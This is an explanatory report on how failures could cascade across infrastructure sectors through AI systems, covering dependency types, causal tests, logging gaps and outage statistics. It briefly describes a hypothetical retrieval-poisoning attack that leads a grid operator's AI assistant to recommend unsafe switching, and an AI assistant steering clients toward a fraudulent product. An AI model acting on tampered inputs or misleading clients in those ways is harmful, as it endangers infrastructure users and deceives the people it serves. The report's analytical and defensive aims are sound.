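# Evidence for cascading failures that cross infrastructure sectors through AI systems

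## What an AI-mediated cross-sector cascade is, and how little has been published on it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or essential services. Its sectors include energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. Hospitals need electricity, power stations need cooling water and data links, and banks need power and telecoms, so a failure in one sector can cause a failure in another. Engineers were studying how this happens well before the current wave of artificial intelligence. The newer worry is that an AI system could start such a failure or spread it from one sector to another. Many authors have raised this possibility, but very few have been able to cite a case.

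Suppose, for example, that an electricity utility uses an AI model to forecast tomorrow's demand, and the forecast for a cold night is too low. The dispatch staff, who decide which power stations run and when, schedule too little generation, and neighbouring utilities have no spare power to sell. The grid operator disconnects several districts to keep the whole grid from collapsing. One of them contains the pumping station that feeds a town's water mains, and some hours later the town has no running water.

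A dependency is a link through which the state of one system affects how another works, such as the cable from the substation to the pumps. A cascade is a sequence in which one failure causes the next. The example here is a cross-sector cascade because a failure in the energy sector causes one in the water sector. It is also AI-mediated, meaning that at least one causal step runs through the output, action or failure of an AI system. New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, adopted a broad definition of AI in September 2026. Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the commission counts any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. This definition includes demand forecasters.

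The first step of the example has a real counterpart. Santee Cooper, a state-owned power and water utility in South Carolina, announced in September 2026 that it was adopting Google's AI tools for weather and load forecasting. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, its finance chief, Tami Wilson, told journalists that a one-degree error in the forecast can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, roughly the needs of tens of thousands of homes. The risk Wilson described was financial, in that a utility short of power on a freezing day might pay up to $100,000 an hour for emergency power. Customers lose supply only if there is no power to buy or no line with spare capacity to carry it.

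A power failure does not always cause a water outage either. Lewis and Petit, analysts at Argonne National Laboratory, use a substation and the pumping stations downstream of it as a standard illustration of dependency in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*. But Hoff, Sparks and colleagues simulated transmission-line outages in linked power and water networks in *Cascading Failure Propagation and Perfect Storms in Interdependent Infrastructures*, and power failures led to no water outage in 96% of the runs. About 3.7% of the runs ended in large cascades across both systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), writing about far larger disasters in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway. The same caution applies to a pathway from forecast error to power cut to water outage.

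### Four kinds of dependency, and failures that only look like cascades

The usual vocabulary for links between sectors comes from *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001), which distinguishes physical, cyber, geographic and logical dependencies. The paper cites the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite as proof that such links are more than a theoretical concern. Its examples are still the clearest, and a Penn State World Campus course on health care infrastructure reproduces them at length.

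In a physical dependency, one system needs the material output of another. A coal-fired power station needs the railway to deliver its coal, and the railway needs electricity from the power station. The cable from substation to pump is also a physical dependency. In a cyber dependency, one system needs information from another, as when a grid or a railway relies on data from the computerised systems that monitor and control it. The forecast sent to the dispatch desk is a cyber dependency, although in the example it stays inside the energy sector. A logical dependency is any link that is not physical, cyber or geographic, and it often involves human choices. For example, low petrol prices lead more people to drive on their summer holidays, which causes traffic congestion.

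Geographic dependency differs from the other types because systems fail together when an event damages their shared location, without one failure causing another. Rinaldi and colleagues imagined a bridge with a power line and a fibre-optic cable beneath it. If the bridge collapses, electricity, communications and road traffic all fail. Engineers call this kind of failure, where several systems fail from one shared cause, a common-mode failure.

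The two patterns are easy to confuse because several sectors go down within a short time in both, but they need different remedies. A backup generator at the pumping station interrupts a cascade from power to water, whereas the only protection against a cable falling into the river is a second cable that takes another route. Real disasters often mix the two and add a third pattern, which specialists call escalation, in which trouble in one sector worsens an independent failure in another, as when a telephone outage slows the repair of storm-damaged power lines. Power engineers often use "cascade" more narrowly, for what happens inside the grid. Dobson explains in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* that each failure there weakens the system and makes further failures more likely, and that the resulting blackout can then lead to failures in transport, communications and water supply.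 The cascade crosses sectors only at that point.

AI may call for a fifth type of dependency. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a coupling at the level of software that traditional risk models do not fully capture. Part of this looks like ordinary cyber dependency, since a forecast or a control signal is information. But two operators who run the same model without exchanging any data fit that type badly. They resemble the two cables under the bridge, except that they share software rather than a location and may be a thousand miles apart.

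### Where AI can sit in the chain

AI can enter a cascade in four quite different places, and general warnings tend to run them together.

Most obviously, an AI system can decide how equipment should run or advise the person who decides. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical control room in which a transmission operator consults an AI assistant that draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker has tampered with one of those documents. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and the operator, tired and short of time, accepts it. Whether the AI acted directly or only advised matters for proving later that it contributed, because if it only advised, an investigator has to ask what the person would have done without the advice.

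AI can also be a component that many operators share. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that reliance on foundation models, large general-purpose models that many separate products are built on, makes failures correlated, because a small defect in the model can reappear wherever it is deployed. They write that cascades like those seen in power and communications networks could arise in AI and "perhaps already do", but they infer this from how complex systems behave and cite no infrastructure incident. Much of the writing on this subject likewise relies on inference rather than documented incidents.

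In other cases AI only prompts people to act. For example, a security team uses an AI model to check its software, and the model finds a serious flaw. Engineers rush out a fix, which crashes the machines it was meant to protect.

Finally, AI uses a lot of the grid's power. In January 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's power system, projected that summer peak demand could grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years, up from 132 gigawatts in its previous assessment. Data centres and AI drive much of the growth, according to Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. Utility Dive reported that Goldman Sachs expects the power demand of American data centres to rise from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment,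 Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that AI depends on power, water and telecoms even as the grid comes to depend on AI. Kolt and colleagues imagine a loop in which AI systems control the water supply that cools the data centres AI systems run on.

A strict definition of "AI-mediated" covers only cascades that involve something an AI system produced, did or failed to do. It excludes data-centre load as such, because a transmission line that overloads when a data centre draws too much power would also have overloaded if an aluminium smelter had drawn the same amount. Data-centre load could count, however, if an AI system helps manage it. Emerald AI, for example, sells software that turns a utility's requests for lower consumption into targets for data centres. If an AI system in that role set the wrong target and a power cut followed, the cascade would be AI-mediated because the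 fault would lie in the system's output.

The rushed repair is harder to classify. An AI system found the flaw, so a loose reading of the term would include the case. The usual test is the counterfactual, or what would have happened if the AI system had been absent, correct or replaced by its fallback. Without the system, perhaps nobody would have changed the software that week. But assuming a correct system changes nothing, because it was already correct and the fault was in the repair. A strict reading would exclude such cases, which seems better because the term would otherwise cover almost any accident in which somebody had earlier consulted an AI system.

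If identical AI models at ten hospitals and five water companies go wrong on the same morning, that is a common-mode failure, and it becomes a cascade only if one of those failures causes another. If the operators all use one model hosted by one company, and that company's service goes down, then one failure has caused the others. Whether it has also crossed sectors depends on whether the AI provider is counted as a sector of its own. Classifying a real event, including the November 2026 outages in the United States, therefore requires first establishing what place AI occupied in it.

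### How far AI is in use

Such cascades are a practical concern because infrastructure operators already use AI. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in a 2024 workshop report that operators had used AI for prediction and for spotting anomalies for many years, and that generative AI was new. Utility Dive's list of current uses in the power industry includes forecasting load and weather, managing trees near power lines, and demand response, in which customers cut their consumption when the grid is under strain.

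Precise figures on utilities' use of AI are scarce. In a 2025 survey by Itron, a company that sells metering and grid technology, 41% of utilities reported "fully integrated AI, analytics, and grid edge intelligence", up from 25% a year earlier, according to Energy Central's *Here's how North American utilities are using AI*. Another 40% had major projects under way. The 41% is probably too high as a measure of AI use, because Itron has a commercial interest in the answer and the question combines AI with ordinary data analysis. A survey of energy companies and utilities published in March by S&P Global (2026) also found wide and aggressive adoption, with uneven returns and sometimes little planning.

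Official figures are even scarcer. The New York commission ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses because, in its words, the actual extent "remains unclear", as Walton reported. Utilities will have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). As of September 2026, the regulators knew of only some uses, including models that predict outages and electricity use, a tool that frees up grid capacity for large customers, and the analysis of drone images of vegetation. Nearly all the figures above concern energy, and they leave out hospitals, railways and most water companies.

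Cascades depend more on what AI is allowed to do than on how many firms have bought it. Verdantix's *AI In Grid Operations*, an analyst firm's summary, describes fast growth in forecasting, planning and equipment monitoring, but only limited use in real-time autonomous control, which utilities restrict because of security, regulation and operating risk. Pendleton and colleagues sound more alarmed and write that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid. Both can be right, since a forecast that every dispatcher relies on may be essential even if it controls no switches. The limits on autonomous use are also loosening. Santee Cooper plans to let AI agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously, though it declined to tell Utility Dive which ones.

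If most AI in the grid advises people, most AI-mediated failures there would pass through a human decision, and investigators would need a record of what the AI had contributed. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who says most utilities would be unable to trace afterwards which information an AI system had used, how it had acted, and why. This is one expert's judgment, but if it is roughly right, an AI system could contribute to a failure without leaving any evidence for investigators to find.

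### What the literature contains

The review by Thapa and colleagues, from August 2026, is the best available measure of how much researchers have written on the subject. The team searched academic databases, major conferences, and government and industry reports for work from January 2015 to January 2026. They screened 250 records and kept 226. They read each one against fifty questions, ten for each of five themes, and assigned it to every theme it addressed.

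| Theme | What it covers | Works | Share of the 226 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New AI-enabled means of attack and defence | 157 | 69% |
| Infiltration pathways | Compromise through data, models and suppliers | 65 | 29% |
| Control authority | Loss of effective human control | 40 | 18% |
| Response capacity | Ability to detect, contain and recover | 35 | 15% |
| Cross-system propagation | Spread of failures from one system to others | 23 | 10% |

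The shares add up to more than 100% because one work can count under several themes. Almost seven times as many works cover new ways to attack or defend as cover how failures spread. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on propagation "comparatively sparse" and say this is because cross-sector cascades are hard to observe and claims about them are hard to check against independent observations.

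They draw four mechanisms from the 23 works. The first is the familiar cascade along existing dependencies, with AI adding new links. For example, a manipulated forecast or dispatch instruction interacts with the grid's protective equipment, and the disturbance spreads to other systems. The second is speed, since failures that once took hours to spread, giving operators time to react, might spread as fast as software can act. The third is the shared model, through which one upstream compromise reaches many operators at once. The fourth is what they call the protective system paradox, in which automated defences make a failure worse, for instance when two protection systems in the same place keep reacting to each other and amplify a disturbance they should have damped.

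Of these, only added links and misfiring defences are mechanisms by which one failure would cause the next. The shared model is mainly a route to common-mode failure, the term Thapa and colleagues use for it. Speed is a property a cascade may have, and the one work they cite for it is an argument about military cyber agents. The contrast with slow physical failures needs some care, because a disturbance inside a power grid can spread faster than its human operators can respond, with no AI involved.

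Most of the works cited for the mechanisms are not observations either. Thapa and colleagues list five as representative of the propagation theme: the argument about military agents, a review of trust and risk in AI agents, a threat model for such agents, a study of a machine-learning method for predicting faults in energy networks, and the 2001 article by Rinaldi and colleagues, which predates all the AI systems at issue. Going by their titles, none of the five is an account of a cascade that took place. Thapa and colleagues hedge accordingly, writing that AI "plausibly introduces" new couplings.

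The number 23 calls for caution because its compilers say their counts measure coverage in the published literature, not how often incidents occur or how much they matter in practice. Other reasons for caution point in opposite directions.

The count of 23 works probably overstates the research on cross-sector cascades. The theme is propagation between systems, and two systems can belong to the same sector. Only one of the ten questions that define the theme is about how a failure that starts in one sector reaches the sectors that depend on it. The others cover topics such as feedback loops, supply chains and network structure, and a work on any of these could be counted.

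This count probably leaves out some relevant work. Thapa and colleagues were reviewing security, so they included safety failures only when these involved a security concern such as misuse, compromise or loss of operational control. That excluded most ordinary accidents. Their main search string also required a term such as "large language models", "foundation models" or "agentic AI". Either criterion could have excluded a paper about a conventional model that made a wrong forecast for a cold night, with no attacker or language model involved. In their version of the chain from forecast to outage, the forecast is "poisoned", meaning that someone deliberately corrupted its data.

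The security focus also explains some of the imbalance in the table, because the search terms included "attack" and "defense" and so favored papers on those subjects. It is unclear how the team arrived at the 250 records they screened. They kept nine out of ten, a high share for a literature search, which suggests that some selection had already happened. The search ended in January 2026, so it missed anything published later that year.

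Even so, search terms alone cannot explain so wide a gap. All five themes had the same number of questions, and security writers have good reason to describe how an attack would spread from one system to the next, since the spread is what would make it serious. Few of them did so in enough detail to be counted. This may be partly because research testbeds, as Thapa and colleagues observe, usually model one bounded system, so the crossing from one sector to another falls outside the experiment. A low count would be equally expected whether AI-mediated cascades hardly ever happened or happened occasionally in organisations that could not reconstruct what their AI systems had done.

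## What would have to be shown, and how many events it would take

To tell whether AI-mediated cascades are rare or merely untraced, investigators need a standard for deciding whether a given event was one. They also need to estimate how many events, or how many years without one, it would take to learn anything about how often such cascades happen.

### Four tests for a single event

An event shows that a failure crossed from one sector to another through an AI system if it passes four tests:

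- Involvement: an output, action or failure of an AI system was a step in the chain.
- Difference: the outcome would have been different if the operator had used no AI system, a correct one, or the fallback, meaning whatever method takes over when the AI system is unavailable.
- Spread: the failure in one sector caused the failure in the other, and the two did not merely share a cause.
- Route: the crossing between the sectors itself ran through the AI system.

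To show that AI was involved in the hypothetical chain from a low demand forecast to a town without water, an investigator would have to show that dispatch staff relied on the AI model's forecast when they scheduled the power stations. Showing that the model produced the forecast would not be enough, because a utility may have several forecasts and staff may adjust any of them.

Invented figures can illustrate the difference test. Suppose demand on the cold night reaches 10,000 megawatts. The AI system forecast 9,400 and the staff added a reserve of 300, so the grid is 300 short and the operator disconnects three districts that use 100 megawatts each. With a correct forecast, nobody would have lost power, provided the utility had idle power stations to start. If every station was already running, a perfect forecast would have changed nothing. If the utility's fallback, an older statistical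 model, would have predicted 9,500, the shortage would have been 200 megawatts and the operator would have disconnected two districts. Compared with the fallback, the AI system caused one extra district to lose power, and it affected the water supply only if the pumping station was in that district. Whether the forecast passes the test depends on what it is compared with, so any claim that an AI system made a difference has to name the alternative.

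The spread test needs care because a cold night can also freeze and burst water mains. If the mains burst at about the time the power went off, the town would have lost its water anyway, and the cold would be a shared cause of both failures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes among the standing problems for theories that reduce causation to regular patterns. The order of events can't rule out a shared cause, which can hit one system before the other. Better evidence of spread would be that the pumps stopped when the voltage disappeared, no backup generator started, and the water tower then emptied at the town's normal rate of consumption.

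The forecast chain fails the route test because the AI system's error stayed inside the energy sector and the failure reached the water sector through an ordinary cable. A different chain would pass if the water company had its own AI system, which used the power utility's price forecast to run the pumps when electricity was cheap. If a fault in the utility's computers produced a false forecast of cheap power at dawn, the AI system would postpone pumping, and the tower would run dry before morning even though the pumps had electricity all night. A generator at the pumping station would protect the town from a power cut, but it wouldn't prevent this failure.

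By the definition given earlier, an event that passes the tests for involvement, difference and spread is an AI-mediated cross-sector cascade. The fourth test, for route, identifies the narrower group in which AI created the path between the sectors. Doubt compounds across the tests, so an investigator who is 80% confident that an event passes each one, given that it passed those before, can be only about 41% confident that it passes all four.

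### Necessary causes, contributing causes and root causes

The difference test is a form of what lawyers call the but-for test, which defines a cause as something without which the outcome would not have happened, or a necessary cause. David Lewis's 1973 theory is the best-known philosophical theory of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis later revised it fairly radically because of doubts about how it handled preemption.

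Preemption occurs when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) gives the example of a shot that kills someone before a poison can. The shot fails the but-for test for causation, because the victim would have died of the poison anyway. In the forecast chain, if the fallback model would also have predicted 9,400 megawatts, the AI forecast led to the power cut, but switching off the AI system would not have prevented it.

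The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that handles such cases, and *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) describes it as a response to the flaws of the but-for test. Under Wright's test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The low forecast, the cold, the lack of spare power next door and the missing generator at the pumping station together suffice to leave the town without water. Without the low forecast, the other conditions in the set no longer suffice, so the forecast is a cause. The missing generator is also a cause, because the test allows an outcome to have several contributing causes.

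The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a rival approach that keeps the but-for question but holds some other facts as they actually were. In the shooting case, if we hold fixed that the poison never took effect, the victim survives without the shot. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a recent version of this approach. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* reports that the approach and a formal version of Wright's test agree in many cases of interest, so an investigator will seldom have to choose between them. The paper also requires the description of the case to include something that differs depending on which candidate caused the outcome. For the forecast chain, that might be a log entry showing which forecast the scheduling software loaded.

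Any account of what happened should include contributing causes, but a count of the cascades that AI has added should exclude those in which the fallback would have been as bad as the AI's forecast.

"Root cause" is a looser term. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) takes from the study of human error the idea of a "chain of causes" that runs from an organisation's practices down to an individual mistake. It describes a scheme from aviation with four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. A root cause is usually far enough back that correcting it would prevent a whole class of accidents, but how far back to go is partly the investigator's choice. In the forecast chain, one investigator might blame training data with too few cold nights, another the manager who set the reserve at 300 megawatts,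 and a third the water company that never bought a generator, and all three could be right.

The investigation of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows the difficulty. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up an expert panel, and the summary on ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* page attributes the event to many interacting factors, among them oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. "There is no single cause," the association's president, Damian Cortinas, said when the final report came out, according to Euronews (2026). The report includes a "root cause tree" diagram, which WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) reproduces. If official investigators conclude that an AI system was not the root cause of an outage, it may still have contributed, and it could still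 pass the four tests.

### The records an investigator needs

Six kinds of record cover most of what the tests require.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings at the time | Difference: an investigator can re-run the system actually in use |
| Inputs and outputs of the AI system | Involvement: what information it received and what it produced |
| Operator actions, including overrides | Involvement and difference: whether staff followed the output |
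| Timestamps from synchronised clocks | Spread: which failure came first |
| A map of dependencies between organisations | Spread and route: which cables, data feeds and services linked the sectors |
| Fallback settings, and what the fallback would have produced | Difference: what would have happened without the AI system |

The organisation that suffers a failure often lacks the evidence to explain it. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) distinguish three levels of access. A model's developer has its internal parameters and training data, a company using the model has logs and settings, and an outside regulator may have only the inputs and outputs. In their worked example, an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can trace this to corrupted training data with high confidence,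 the firm reaches a medium-confidence finding, and the regulator cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or its inputs. An electricity utility that buys its forecasts from a vendor would be in the firm's position.

Vendors can also replace a model without telling anyone, so investigators may end up testing a different system from the one in use during the event. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties each output to the exact version and configuration that produced it. They describe this capability as still missing.

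Some AI use leaves no official record. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for tools that staff adopt without approval or documentation, such as a public chatbot that an engineer consults while troubleshooting. An investigator who does not know about the conversation will not ask for it. Even for approved systems, the inventories of models, data sources and outside services are immature, so operators often cannot draw the AI part of a dependency map.

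Other records are kept only for a limited time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI company Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) notes that under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation for ten years but need to keep logs for only six months. The EU has postponed the logging requirement to December 2027 for most of these systems, and for nearly all of them the Act lets providers decide what the logs contain.

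Six months is short compared with how long real investigations take. For the Iberian blackout, collecting the data alone took five months and around 150 formal requests, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025). More than 75 experts worked through over 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. The final report appeared almost eleven months after the event. If investigators began to suspect an AI system only late in such an inquiry, its logs might already have been deleted.

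The Iberian inquiry also lacked some ordinary records, even though the power sector has investigated blackouts for decades. According to passages of the final report quoted by WattClarity, the panel could not establish why some generators had disconnected, because their owners had no fault recordings. It also could not put the events in order, because many happened within a very short time and not all clocks agreed closely enough. These problems arose within one sector, so a cascade that runs from a power company through a software vendor to a water company will probably be harder to reconstruct.

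Finally, researchers cannot switch off a city's grid to see what would have happened. Thapa and colleagues list continuous operation and limited testing windows among the conditions that separate infrastructure from the laboratory. Simulation can replace a live test where engineers understand the physics well. Some commentators had blamed the Iberian blackout on a shortage of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist sudden changes in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* recounts how the expert panel applied the difference test to this claim, analysing what more inertia would have done and finding that the Spanish and Portuguese grid would still have lost synchronism.

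A similar exercise for an AI system ranges from easy to very hard. A conventional forecasting model usually returns the same number for the same inputs, so a utility that has kept the model and the inputs can re-run the cold night in minutes. A large language model is often less predictable. Mahale cites a measurement in which researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times at the setting that should remove randomness and got 80 different answers because the load on the servers varied.

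Multi-step systems add another problem, which Mahale demonstrates on a toy example with a known answer. Of its four steps, one retrieves information, one acts on it, and two have no effect on the result. If an analyst changes one step and reruns all the later ones with fresh randomness, one of the useless steps gets exactly the same score as the decisive retrieval, because the rerun has changed the retrieval too. Replaying the original randomness avoids this, and the useless steps score zero. But on about one run in ten the retrieval also scores zero, because its direct effect and its effect through the later step cancel out. A replay that shows no effect is therefore not enough to rule out a component as a cause. Replay also requires the system to have recorded how it generated its random choices, which takes no extra effort to design in but can't be added afterwards.

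Even good logs may not show which step caused a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study of failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents passed work to one another. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Newer methods may well do better, but Mahale's toy example suggests that part of the difficulty is that the question can have more than one reasonable answer. In that example, a rule that selects the point at which the outcome became inevitable always chose the acting step, while a rule that selects the step whose own choice mattered most chose the retrieval step in 52 of 60 runs. Mahale regards both answers as defensible.

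### How many events, or how many quiet years

One event that passed all four tests would prove that such cascades can happen. Showing how often they happen, or that AI is making them more frequent, would take far more events.

If no cascade has been recorded in *n* years, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only average rates above about 3/*n* a year. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that cascades occur independently at a steady average rate of *r* a year, so the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. Ten years without a cascade are therefore consistent with a rate of 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends considering other confidence levels when a study has seen no events. At 99%, the limit after ten years is 0.46 a year. The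 record is much shorter for generative AI, which CSET described as new to infrastructure in 2024, and three years without a cascade would be consistent with a rate of one a year.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that have not shown up in a trial. When a study claims that a drug did no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. Both questions apply to infrastructure, though the first is harder to answer, given the state of the records.

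If cascades occur at a known base rate of one a year and AI doubles that rate, an analyst would expect eighteen events over nine years instead of nine. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5%, the analyst should announce an increase only if at least 15 events occur in that time. A doubled rate would produce that many about 79% of the time, so detecting a doubling with the usual 80% chance of success takes roughly nine years. The time needed is inversely proportional to the base rate of events that reach the analyst, so at ten a year it falls to about eleven months.

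| True base rate | All events reported | Half reported | One in ten reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a decade | 90 years | 180 years | 900 years |
| One a year | 9 years | 18 years | 90 years |
| Ten a year | 11 months | 22 months | 9 years |

Smaller effects take much longer to detect. At one event a year, detecting a 20% increase would take more than 160 years. The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the old rate exactly. An analyst who had to estimate it from the record would need nearly twenty years of data from before the change and as many from after it. Even then, the analyst would know only that cascades had become more common. Extreme weather and growing demand for power could also cause an increase, so somebody would still have to apply the tests to individual events.

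Under-reporting lengthens these times and also weakens the evidence from quiet years. If half of all cascades go unreported, the true rate could be as high as 0.6 a year even after ten years without a report. If only one in ten is reported, it could be as high as three a year. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99% of residents report having had no burglary, which is probably safer than one where 10% report this and the rest don't respond. A change in the reporting rate can mislead more than a low but steady rate, because a new law that raised the share of events reported from half to all would double the count even if the number of events stayed the same. Drug regulators face this problem too, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side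 effect is.

Long observation periods are less useful because AI changes quickly. If a utility replaces its AI system every two years, a nine-year study covers four or five systems, and a good record for the early ones may be weak evidence about the latest. Two years without a cascade under one system are still consistent with a rate of 1.5 cascades a year.

Pooling data from several countries reduces the number of years needed. Ten countries with no cascades for ten years provide a hundred country-years, which lowers the upper limit to 0.03 cascades per country per year. This assumes that the countries have similar grids, AI use and reporting, and that they are independent of one another. If operators in all ten rely on one AI model, the hundred country-years contain far fewer than a hundred independent observations.

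Counting near misses as well as cascades would provide more events to analyze. A utility could count the nights on which an AI forecast was dangerously low but reserves covered the gap. If there are ten such nights for every cascade, and one cascade a year, the utility would record ten near misses a year, and a doubling would show up within a year. This works only if the ratio of near misses to cascades stays the same, and AI might change it. A model that forecasts ordinary winters better than its predecessor, but fails badly in weather unlike any in its training data, would produce fewer near misses and more cascades. An analyst who counted only the near misses would wrongly conclude that the grid was becoming safer.

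## What records of past outages show about failures crossing sectors

Failures crossed from one sector to another long before operators used AI, and records of those failures give a rough base rate. The broadest count comes from news reports. Studies of single disasters give more detail about what failed and when. Utilities' logs are the best evidence of how one outage leads to another, but they cover only the power grid.

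### Cascades in the news

Researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, kept a database of serious infrastructure failures around the world and added to it daily from news reports. Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues searched it for patterns in European failures in *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (2009), when it held more than 2,375 incidents. The same team's follow-up, *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (2010), extended the analysis to June 2009, when the database held more than 4,500 events. The European part came to 1,749 incidents in 29 countries, according to *Review on modeling and simulation of interdependent critical infrastructure systems* (Ouyang, 2014).

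Both analyses found that fewer sectors start cascades than many dependency models suggest. They also found hardly any reports of interdependency, which in this literature means that two systems rely on each other, so a failure can travel back to where it began. Ouyang reports two such cases out of the 1,749.

*The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) gives the team's fullest interpretation. The team coded an event as "cascade initiating" if it caused an event in another infrastructure, and as "cascade resulting" if an event in another infrastructure had caused it. Contrary to the thinking at the time, cascades were not rare. But they followed a small number of one-way paths around energy and telecommunications, and most stopped quickly. According to a summary of the media data in *Time-based critical infrastructure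 dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016), systems four or five steps along a chain seldom failed. Power and telecoms companies supply almost everyone, so a failure at one of them can disrupt several sectors at once without any of those sectors disrupting another.

In 2004, a pipe feeding the cooling plant at a telecoms centre in Rome broke. The water knocked out the main power supply, and the backup generators would not start. According to Stergiopoulos and colleagues, Fiumicino airport closed its check-in desks, banks and post offices suffered delays, and the power distributor ACEA lost remote monitoring and control of its network. Each of these disruptions followed directly from the failure at the telecoms centre. ACEA's loss of monitoring could have led to a power cut, but Stergiopoulos and colleagues list none.

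The British part of the TNO data yields a rough rate. Bloomfield, Chozos and Nobles (2009), in *Infrastructure interdependency analysis*, a feasibility study for British government bodies, report that 19 of 125 incidents over about six years spread to another infrastructure. That is 15% of the incidents, or about three cascades a year. (The same passage gives the number of British incidents as 203 without reconciling the two figures. With the larger number the share falls to 9%, but the yearly count does not change.)

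At a rate of three cross-sector cascades a year, an analyst using the method described earlier would need about three years to detect a doubling. To double the rate, AI would have to cause as many of these cascades as everything else combined. If AI raised the rate by only a fifth, detecting the increase would take about fifty years.

The 15% figure is probably too high as a share of all failures, and three a year is probably too low as a count of cascades. Journalists are more likely to report a failure that closes an airport than one that stays inside a substation, and they miss many small failures. Bloomfield and colleagues write that smaller incidents are poorly documented or undocumented, and that many of the well-informed operators they consulted had been surprised by a dependency. Failures that a company or government keeps secret never enter such a database. The studies also sort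 failures by sector rather than by the software involved, so they don't show how many of the 19 British cascades, if any, passed through an automated system.

Ouyang offers three possible reasons why the recorded cascades were so shallow: operators managed their dependencies well, the dependencies were weak, or the later steps were too technical for reporters to notice. If cascades stopped because staff had time to step in, failures that spread through AI systems at the speed of software could go further than the old record suggests, but the extra speed would make little difference if the dependencies were weak.

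Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that their findings weaken the case for more intrusive public oversight of infrastructure. The findings count against the claim that unknown dependencies are everywhere. They are less reassuring about harm, because a few large cascades could still do much of the damage even if most stop quickly. And if good management stopped the cascades, existing rules might have contributed to it.

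### Disasters, and the Iberian blackout

Ouyang identifies common patterns in what happens after the power fails in large disasters, including the 1998 ice storm in Canada, the 2003 North American blackout and the 2004 Florida hurricanes. Power cuts stopped traffic signals, water pumps and cash machines. Most filling stations could not pump fuel, and drivers looking for a working station caused traffic jams. Mobile phone networks also lost power, which made grid repairs harder to coordinate.

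The sectors most affected by a disaster can change as it goes on. Ouyang describes a database that Wallace and colleagues built from three months of incident reports after the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001. Power and transport had many incidents linked to other systems, but only in the first week. Banking, government and the emergency services were increasingly affected as restoration went on. A record that ended after a few days would have missed much of the effect on banking.

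Disasters are poor evidence that failures spread between sectors, however, because a disaster can damage several sectors at once. In the World Trade Center data, disruptions were significantly correlated in half of all pairs of infrastructure systems, but the collapse of the towers alone could have produced those correlations. Researchers who studied the 2010 earthquake in Chile used a finer method, measuring how far one service's recovery curve lagged behind another's. A lag is some evidence of spread, but one would also appear if repair crews always fixed power before telephones.

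A single case can show that a failure crossed sectors if someone has traced the links. In December 2005 an oil depot at Buncefield, north of London, exploded and wrecked the nearby premises of an IT company, Northgate Information Solutions. Its servers held patient records and admissions systems for several hospitals, a payroll scheme worth about £1.4 billion, and data for local authorities, as Bloomfield and colleagues recount. The first link was geographic, and the second was a cyber dependency of many customers in different sectors on one supplier. Customers of a company hosting a shared AI model would have the same kind of dependency.

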